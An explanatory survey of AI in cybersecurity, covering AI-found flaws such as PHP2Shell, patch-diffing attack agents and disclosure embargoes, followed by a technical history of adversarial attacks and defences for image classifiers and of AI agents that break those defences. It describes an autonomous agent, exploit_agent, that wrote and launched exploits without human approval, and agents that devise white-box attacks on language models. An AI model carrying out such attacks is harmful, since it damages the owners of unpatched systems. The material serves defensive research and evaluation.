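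OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one part of it, which began in June with the security company Trail of Bits. Security engineers review the models' findings before they reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software, then help the volunteers write patches. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that in October OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, with a focus on organisations that provide essential services and have few security staff.

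### How attackers have used the same tools

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. It let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, because the tool's developer had written a mistaken assumption of trust into the login rules. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered them.

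The evidence that the criminals used AI is indirect. Their script contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of code from language models. Google said it was highly confident that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, and did not think the model was its own Gemini. The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

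Attackers have a more obvious use for AI once a patch is out, because a model has far less to read when it studies the patch than when it searches the whole program for a zero-day. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes exploit_agent, a system that Google reported in November 2026 after finding it on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system ran around the clock. It compared versions of popular web software from before and after security fixes, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it at sites still running the old version. No person approved the individual attacks. Google said it had not seen attackers automate the whole sequence before.

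The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests that its operator had broken into some systems, though not necessarily with this tool. According to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026), Google found that agents used in such attacks often generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, which can make them easier to detect than human attackers. Google also found that many model-written exploits do not work.

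Attackers have still used models to move quickly. Mynavi News also describes attacks in August 2026 on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Within four days of the disclosure of two flaws in it, attackers had apparently used language models to develop and test an exploit, choose targets and launch a large campaign. In another case, a defender's AI agent, made by the company Hacktron, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

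The same article reports Google's wider figures, in which vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in the whole of 2025, a rise from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Exploited zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, so n-days, the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, must have risen from roughly 3 a month to 7. Zero-days still made up more than half of the total, but most of the growth came from n-days. Google considers it possible that attackers find AI more useful for working from patches than for finding new flaws. These figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because attackers would also have exploited more n-days if they had more disclosures to choose from.

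Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had known attacks, so defenders could ignore most of them if they could predict which ones attackers would choose. Flaws that AI finds seem more likely to matter, since half of those that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is mostly because researchers tend to point their agents at critical infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of privilege. Its count of AI discoveries is also incomplete because public records have no standard way of marking them.

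### Time to exploit and time to patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation started before the patch was released. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that this is now routine.

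A negative mean does not show that attackers exploit most flaws before the patch. Suppose they exploit four flaws 5 days after the patch and a fifth flaw 55 days before it. The mean is then

$$\frac{4 \times 5 - 55}{5} = -7$$

days, although four of the five attacks came after the patch. Early discovery of a few zero-days can therefore pull the mean down a long way. The average also leaves out all the flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority.

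AI probably explains little of the fall up to 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) concludes that 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. The attacks that Google linked to AI came in 2026, so a useful comparison would need figures for that year.

CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle of a large organisation at 30 to 60 days. Administrators have to test a patch, install it in stages and prepare to reverse it if something breaks. If exploitation starts a week before the patch is released, the organisation's machines would be exposed for 37 to 67 days. This estimate is rough because the week is a mean for exploited flaws, while the 30 to 60 days is a typical range for patching in general, and the two figures come from different data. Organisations may also install patches for the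 most dangerous flaws much sooner than the rest.

Defenders can gain most by fixing or shielding known flaws faster. Even if vendors found every flaw before attackers did and the first seven days of exposure disappeared, most of the exposure would remain. CERT-EU advises organisations to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within days, and to use firewalls or temporary restrictions where they can't. A web application firewall can block requests that match a known attack before they reach the unpatched program, which is often called virtual patching. Its operator can update the rules for thousands of customers within hours. The underlying flaw remains, so an attacker who finds a different way to reach it may get past the rules.

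### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Wikipedia's software and, by one security company's estimate, about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which let attackers run code on a web server without logging in. Almost every PHP version released in the previous decade had at least one of the flaws.

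Both flaws can occur when PHP abandons a request, typically because it has run out of memory. PHP may then leave behind half-prepared data, or references to memory it has already released, and later treat them as valid. An attacker can use this error to write to the server's memory. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by *WIRED* and *The Guardian*, researchers had identified some of the underlying faults in 2024 but judged them too complicated to exploit.

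OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* gives timelines from the two companies that discovered a PHP flaw that had gone unfixed for more than a decade. OpenAI invited one of them, the security company Calif, to join Patch the Planet on 30 July. Calif's researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP on 1 August, and Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, independently found the same flaw on 19 August, within three weeks of Calif's discovery, and reported it on 24 August.

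Both teams that found the flaw that August used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker with the same models might have found it then too. However, a single famous case is not enough to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered.

The researchers disagree about how much credit the models deserve. Wiz claims that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. Wiz has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells security products and its parent company makes one of the models. Austin says that he used no models or tools that others could not get, and cautions that no model finds every bug with simple prompts. If he is right, the discovery depended more on human skill, but it is also less likely that restricted access to the best models kept this attack out of criminals' hands.

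The PHP developers had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October. Details leaked on the 20th, according to The Hacker News, and the developers released the patches on the 21st. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had added protective rules about nine hours before the announcement. It counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it and millions within a day or so. Amazon's sensors also recorded attempts before disclosure. The attackers may have learned of the flaws from the leak, but Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Amazon did not know how they had found out.

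Reports conflict on how widely the flaws were exploited. Amazon described them as broadly exploited, while the PHP Foundation said three days after the patch that it had seen no successful attacks. Austin thought exploitation was not yet widespread. These sources may have been counting different things, since firewalls and sensors record attempts whether or not the target is vulnerable. The flaws still disrupted the British government, which took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates.

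Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, who expects that many forgotten applications and devices with PHP built in will never be patched. One widely used source of PHP packages, maintained by a volunteer, had no update ready on the day. The PHP team wrote minimal fixes for three versions it no longer supports, but within days it had to warn of a related flaw that affected even fully patched releases.

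### Maintainers and the secrecy before a patch

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies and governments depend on, and AI has increased the number of bug reports they have to read. Sending a false report takes almost no effort, but a maintainer may spend hours trying to reproduce the problem. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026. In April, HackerOne, which runs such schemes for many organisations, stopped accepting new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. CERT-EU attributes both decisions to large numbers of AI-generated reports.

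Some of those reports were accurate, which made the problem harder because maintainers can't ignore senders who are sometimes right and have to check each report. The 2025 competition suggests one remedy. Its scoring rewarded demonstrations and patches as well as discoveries, and a report with a working test and a proposed fix takes less time to assess. But the maintainer still has to check that the fix removes the whole flaw and doesn't break anything else, and a model can write patches much faster than a volunteer can review them.

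Faster exploitation also puts pressure on embargoes. The few people who know about a newly reported flaw usually agree to keep it secret until a patch is ready. The embargo on PHP2Shell lasted about two months and grew to include the PHP developers, AI companies, security firms, hosting providers and several governments. Each new participant could help protect more users but also increased the risk of a leak.

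A vague hint about an undisclosed software flaw may now be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language's compiler, who had heard roughly what one such flaw was about. His AI agents used that hint to find the flaw before the public patch was available. This is one expert's experience, with no count of the hints that led nowhere. It is still plausible, because knowing which component is at fault, or that the fault concerns file names, removes most of the code from the search.

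Open-source projects often develop fixes in public, which makes it particularly hard for them to avoid giving hints about flaws. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes a flaw in the web server nginx that Calif's researchers found with Claude's help. The fix appeared in the public code on 24 March 2026. The same day, before any announcement had named the affected component, an automated AI monitor detected the change and produced a test that crashed the old version. An attacker would still need to do more work to turn the crash into a working exploit, but would know where to start.

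Projects could prepare fixes in private and publish them only with the finished release, but they would lose outside review. They could also release small updates so often that a security fix attracts little attention. Schneier quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks current embargo practices appear incompatible with discovery at this speed. OpenAI has proposed a framework in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and governments would verify flaws and prepare protections together. This would get firewall rules to more people before the announcement, as happened with PHP, but more people could also accidentally reveal something.

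Shorter embargoes leave less time for the secret to leak or for someone else to find the flaw. They also give vendors less time to test the patch and warn the people who need it. If a rushed patch breaks working systems, administrators will be slower to install the next one.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

AI may favour defenders partly because they have better access to their own software. A company that sells closed software has the source code and the designers' notes, while an attacker may have only the finished program. The company can run a model on every change before customers receive it, and programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak may give it a better model than attackers can get. Fixing a flaw also has a permanent benefit. CERT-EU attributes the current flood of discoveries to decades in which vendors spent too little on security, and expects cleaner software as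 a result. On this view, attackers are relying on a stock of old flaws that defenders can now eliminate.

Defenders' advantages are uneven. Attackers can also read open-source code. A hospital that buys software has to wait for the vendor to repair it. Early access lasts only until competing models catch up, and CERT-EU observes that models anyone can download and strip of safeguards have been closing the gap. Smaller projects may not get early access at all.

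Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find and fix as many as they can without breaking the program. A simple calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a program has *N* flaws left and an attacker has the same independent chance *q* of finding and exploiting each. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of 20 flaws, the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. If a better model doubles the chance for each flaw to 10%, the success rate rises to 88%. If defenders then use the same model to remove half of the flaws, the rate only falls back to about 65%. Defenders gain only if they remove flaws faster than attackers improve at finding the rest.

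The model in this calculation assumes that fixing a flaw removes it from every machine. The case that attackers have the advantage is strongest where this assumption fails. A vendor can write a patch in an afternoon but cannot make customers install it. Until they do, each flaw a defender finds also gives attackers another patch to study. Finding more flaws could therefore make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe for a time, even as the software improves. Most of this risk falls on owners of old routers and abandoned websites, and users whose devices update automatically largely avoid it.

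CERT-EU argues that responsible use of AI adds work for defenders that attackers can skip, because defenders have to verify each finding and test each fix. Errors still hurt attackers, though, because a failed exploit may alert the target. Google's observations of noisy agents and broken exploits suggest that this happens often. A failure matters little to a criminal who tries thousands of websites and needs only a few successes, but it matters much more to a spy who wants to enter one network unnoticed.

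Defenders therefore seem likely to do best with well-funded products that update automatically, and worst with software that nobody maintains. Basic precautions still help in both cases. CERT-EU, citing work by the UK's AI Security Institute, advises organisations to keep several layers of defence and detect intrusions early, so that one exploited flaw does not give an attacker the whole network.

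### How to tell whether the stock of flaws is shrinking

The doubling of monthly disclosures in 2026 is consistent with both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. Defenders may be using up a limited stock of flaws, or the supply may be so large that the extra discoveries hardly reduce it. The security expert Jake Williams told *WIRED* that more old bugs would surface but that there was "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Testing that claim requires measuring how many such bugs remain.

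One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws in a program, a second team independently finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the teams find 40 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 100. The teams have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain to be found. If they repeated the exercise after each round of fixes, a falling estimate would be evidence of progress.

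The formula for estimating how many flaws remain from the overlap between two teams' findings assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same model violate the first assumption because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. Their large overlap would make the number of remaining flaws look smaller than it is. Teams should therefore use different models and methods, though the estimate will still mostly miss flaws that are hard for everyone to find.

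A project could also freeze a version of its code, search it repeatedly with a fixed budget and record how many serious flaws each search finds. A decline would show that the current model was running out of flaws it could find. The project should then try a stronger model on the same code. If that model finds many more, the earlier decline was weak evidence of how many flaws remained. The PHP faults that people had seen in 2024 and judged too hard to exploit are a similar case.

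The age of newly found flaws would also help show whether the stock of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. As searchers exhaust the old flaws, a growing share of discoveries should come from recently written code. In 2026, searchers were still finding serious flaws more than a decade old in some of the world's most widely used software. Attackers' behaviour gives indirect evidence, since they should find fewer zero-days and pay more for them as the stock shrinks. The rise in exploited zero-days from 8 to 11 a month is evidence against a shrinking stock, though better detection could account for some of the rise.

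New software keeps introducing new flaws. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related programs between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents, which few organisations had used a few years earlier.

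## Adversarial examples against image classifiers

Someone who slightly changes the pixels of a photograph, often by too little for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give it a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. No particular line of code causes this weakness, so programmers cannot fix it by rewriting a few faulty lines, as they usually can with an ordinary software flaw. Researchers have published hundreds of defences since 2013 and later broken many of them.

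Most of the experiments give the attacker white-box access and limit how much each pixel may change. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may alter every one.

### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a small grey picture, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each pixel by 0.03, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

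$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3.0$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Each one moves the score up or down by 0.0003, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.03$$

The attacker's changes are therefore 100 times as effective as random noise. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 1.5 means 82% confidence in one label. The attack lowers the score to −1.5 and the confidence to 18%, while random noise changes the confidence by less than half a percentage point. So a classifier can classify grainy photos correctly and still fail under attack. Larger pictures give the attacker a bigger advantage, because the ratio between the two changes in score is the square root of the number of inputs.

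Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Most components of a deep network behave linearly over wide ranges, so the calculation is often a fair approximation for small changes to the input, even though the network as a whole is not linear.

### Two gradient attacks

In a deep network the attacker has no single list of weights to read off. The gradient replaces it. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, uses the gradient once:

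1. Calculate the loss *L*(*x*, *y*) for the image *x* and its correct label *y*.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Raise each pixel by the permitted amount ε if its gradient is positive, and lower it by ε if its gradient is negative.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the valid brightness range.

The gradient is accurate only near the starting image, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

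1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip every pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often hundreds of times, and restart from other random points if the attack fails.

As a formula, the repeated step is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

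where Proj does the clipping. A related attack by Carlini and Wagner searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the largest loss within a fixed limit. All these methods depend on a gradient that points somewhere useful, and a defence can spoil the gradient without making the classifier any more reliable.

### From distillation to obfuscated gradients

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical search to find tiny changes that made networks mislabel images. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures. Goodfellow's team then developed the fast gradient sign method, which produced such images quickly enough to use them in training. Their network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the altered images, and training on such images reduced the figure to 17.9%. But they tested the network with the same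 one-step attack they had used to train it, and researchers later found that attacks with many steps still fooled models trained this way.

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. They trained one network normally and a second one on the first network's probabilities instead of the labels. During training they divided the scores by a large constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and they removed it when the network went into use. They reported that the attack success rate on a digit classifier fell from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

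Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that a network trained with defensive distillation was as easy to fool as an ordinary one. The defence trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, dividing its scores by a constant during training but not afterwards. Without the constant, the scores were so large that the probability of the top label rounded to 1 and the gradient rounded to 0, so existing attacks could not use the gradient to decide how to change the image. Carlini and Wagner calculated gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image they tried.

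Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Some trained a second network to do this, while others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or inside the classifier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. One detector, which switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied, forced them to make larger changes to the images. The others mostly detected by-products of particular attacks.

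Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked at nine defences from one major conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They distinguished three causes of useless gradients and had an answer to each:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step when calculating the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For a step that removes noise, simply pretending that it leaves the image unchanged often works.
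- Some defences change the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and so finds changes that work against most of them.
- Some defences involve such long computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the long computation.

Researchers who propose a defence now often check for these problems. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes two common checks. An attack with more steps should succeed more often, and an attacker with white-box access should do better than one who can only send queries. If a defence fails either check, the gradient is probably misleading.

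### Thirteen defences that their inventors had attacked

Researchers also began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr's team chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its inventors had reported. The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried.

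One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately disrupted the gradient. Each layer of the network kept only its largest outputs and set the rest to zero. The version with the best reported results kept a tenth of the outputs. A tiny change in the image changes which outputs are largest, so the network's scores change abruptly, and the gradient describes only the small flat area between two of these jumps. Against pixel changes of up to 8/255, the inventors reported 13.1% robust accuracy for k-Winners-Take-All alone and 50.0% when it was combined with adversarial training.

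Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent with 400 steps instead of the inventors' 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack succeeded only by luck. They then averaged over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps in the loss and revealed its general slope. Following this slope, the attack lowered the accuracy of the two networks to 0% and 0.16%. The defence had therefore removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives on its own. The inventors had assumed that attacks using the gradient are always stronger than attacks using only the network's answers, which is false when the gradient is useless.

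Another of the thirteen defences, from *The Odds are Odd*, was a detector that added random noise to the image many times and compared the network's scores with and without the noise. It relied on the paper's finding that noise changed the scores of adversarial examples much more than those of ordinary images. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

The attacks in their tests were detectable for one of two reasons. Attacks designed to make the smallest change leave the image very close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise pushes it back. Projected gradient descent makes the network far more confident in the wrong label than it ever is about a normal picture. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered their own image until the network gave it the same scores. The network mislabelled every image altered this way, with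 normal confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise needs more computation and caught only 10%, because running more tests with the same overall rate of false alarms requires a looser threshold for each. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini, who took part in this work, was less worried that the defences had failed than that they had failed for the same reasons as those of 2018. Several of the papers had wrongly argued, at length, that their results did not come from broken gradients. He blamed incentives, among other things, because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Each large conference was also receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences and had too few reviewers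 who knew how to check them.

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training was the main exception among the defences that Athalye's team examined. Madry and colleagues had put it into its standard form in 2017. They looked for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \right]$$

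This is the defender's min-max problem, with the set of permitted attacks limited to changes δ that move no pixel by more than ε. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the training images. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the network as it is now, to find a damaging change to each image.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

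The attack in step 2 is adaptive and starts afresh every time the network's parameters change. A network that had learned to resist earlier altered images but not new ones would still have a high loss, and step 3 would correct it. By contrast, most of the defences that failed had faced a serious attack only after their inventors had finished them, if at all.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used to generate the training examples is strong. If that attack takes a single step, the network can learn to distort its gradient so that the step misses, but an attacker who takes several smaller steps still succeeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With changes of up to 8/255, a single-step method with added noise kept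 22.7% robust accuracy, compared with 23.8% for ten-step training. At 32/255, the single-step method kept no robust accuracy, while ten-step training kept about 4%. Ten-step training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training, because the network has to process every image once for each step and once more for the update.

No theorem guarantees the result, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst change. The evidence for it is that attempts to break it have failed. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Madry's team reported about 46% robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255. Much stronger attacks have since reduced the figure for their network to about 44%, a very small correction by the standards of this field.

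### What adversarial training costs

Networks trained this way make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with the best available figures for ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

| Images and permitted change | Robust models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
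| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The total distance in the second row is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bunzel had no figure for exactly the same design for about half of the models, and used one for a related design instead. Without those models, the losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points rather than from 3.5 to 17.5. The comparison may still understate the losses, since some robust models were trained on many extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have.

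Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can mean many more errors. One of the most robust models on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model labels 99.5% correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking.

The training also protects poorly against kinds of attack it did not include. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests networks against an attacker who may change only 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. The accuracy of a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel fell to as low as 7.4%, while a smaller network trained against attacks on a few pixels kept about 32%. Defenders can train against several kinds of attack at once, but each one adds computing time and usually lowers accuracy.

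### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a given image. Among these defences, randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, works best with large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

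Suppose the network labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who moves the image by a total distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when *r* is small compared with σ, so the share of cats cannot change much, whatever the network does elsewhere. In the worst case it falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

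where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which holds for every *r* smaller than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attacker could change a single colour value by up to 0.64 on the scale from 0 to 1 without changing the label. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the certificate covers only changes below 0.64/√3,072, or about 0.012 per value. That is 3 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the usual test. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, the certificate covers less than half a level per value.

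The proof needs no assumptions about how the attacker searches, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it. However, it guarantees only that the label will not change within the radius, so the certified label may be wrong. The owner also has to estimate *p* from samples, and Cohen's team used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to obtain certificates with a 0.1% chance of error. Noise obscures the image, so a larger σ extends the radius but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the team certified correct labels for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee usually does not cover a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it, because these changes fall far outside the radius even though a person still recognises the picture at once.

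A certificate gives a lower bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper bound.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

After so many weak tests, researchers wanted one that the inventor of a defence could not weaken by choosing bad settings. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists two versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which changes random square patches. Square Attack uses only the network's scores, so it can succeed where the gradient is useless. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defences, it measured lower accuracy than had been reported for almost all of them.

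RobustBench ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It excludes some defences that AutoAttack cannot test properly, such as networks whose gradients are zero. In April 2026 the leading model for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255, and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, after adversarial training with 300 million additional synthetic images. The leading model for CIFAR-100 had only 42.66% robust accuracy.

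Better data and larger networks have therefore raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 30 points since Madry's work, with essentially the same method. Bartoldson's team predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and datasets grew further. From a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%. Some of the permitted changes alter the tiny pictures so much that they no longer clearly show the original object, so part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself.

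A standard attack can also give misleading results. AutoAttack calculates new images for every network it tests, but it always uses the same method, and a defence may happen to resist that method in particular. MeanSparse adds a step to Bartoldson's network that removes small variations in its internal signals. The modified network has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it first. When researchers replaced the added step with a smooth approximation, as Athalye's team had done in 2018, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. In July 2026, Bunzel still described MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the 75.28% figure.

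Some inventors of defences now prepare for this problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with typical examples of each class and includes an abrupt choice between options. Wang expects ordinary gradient attacks to fail against it even if it is not robust, so he attacks several smoother stand-ins and tests the altered images on the real classifier. This is much better than running AutoAttack alone, although the defence's inventor still chooses the stand-ins.

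### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to each defence. In 2020 the only automation was fixed programs such as AutoAttack. Language models can now read a paper, work through its code and change their approach when something fails, so researchers have begun to test whether the models can do the tuning.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break such defences. The researchers filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code (set-up described in a preprint of the same work by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because the software had aged, and ended up with 51 versions. They added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a student course. Each agent received the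 code, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images to alter. It succeeded if it lowered the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its normal value.

In the final results, a combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but 37% of the real defences. The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so the exercises would have been a poor way to compare the two models.

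In the preprint, an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could run 31 of the 51 real defences in a usable form and calculate gradients through 22 of them. It successfully carried out the fast gradient sign method against 13 and projected gradient descent against 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, in understanding and rewriting awkward code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right remedy when obfuscated gradients were the obstacle. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

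The agents broke some published defences without human help, which refutes the strongest form of Tramèr's claim but not the more careful form. Where they succeeded, they mostly connected a standard attack to unfamiliar code. They failed at the task Tramèr's team had in mind, working out why an attack had failed and designing a better one. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues think this helped little, because adding the attack paper to the agent's instructions did not noticeably raise its success rate.

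These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become far better at closely related work such as exploiting software, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for what newer agents could do. There is also evidence that agents can now design attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed white-box attack algorithms against language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that such agents could become the minimum test for any new defence.

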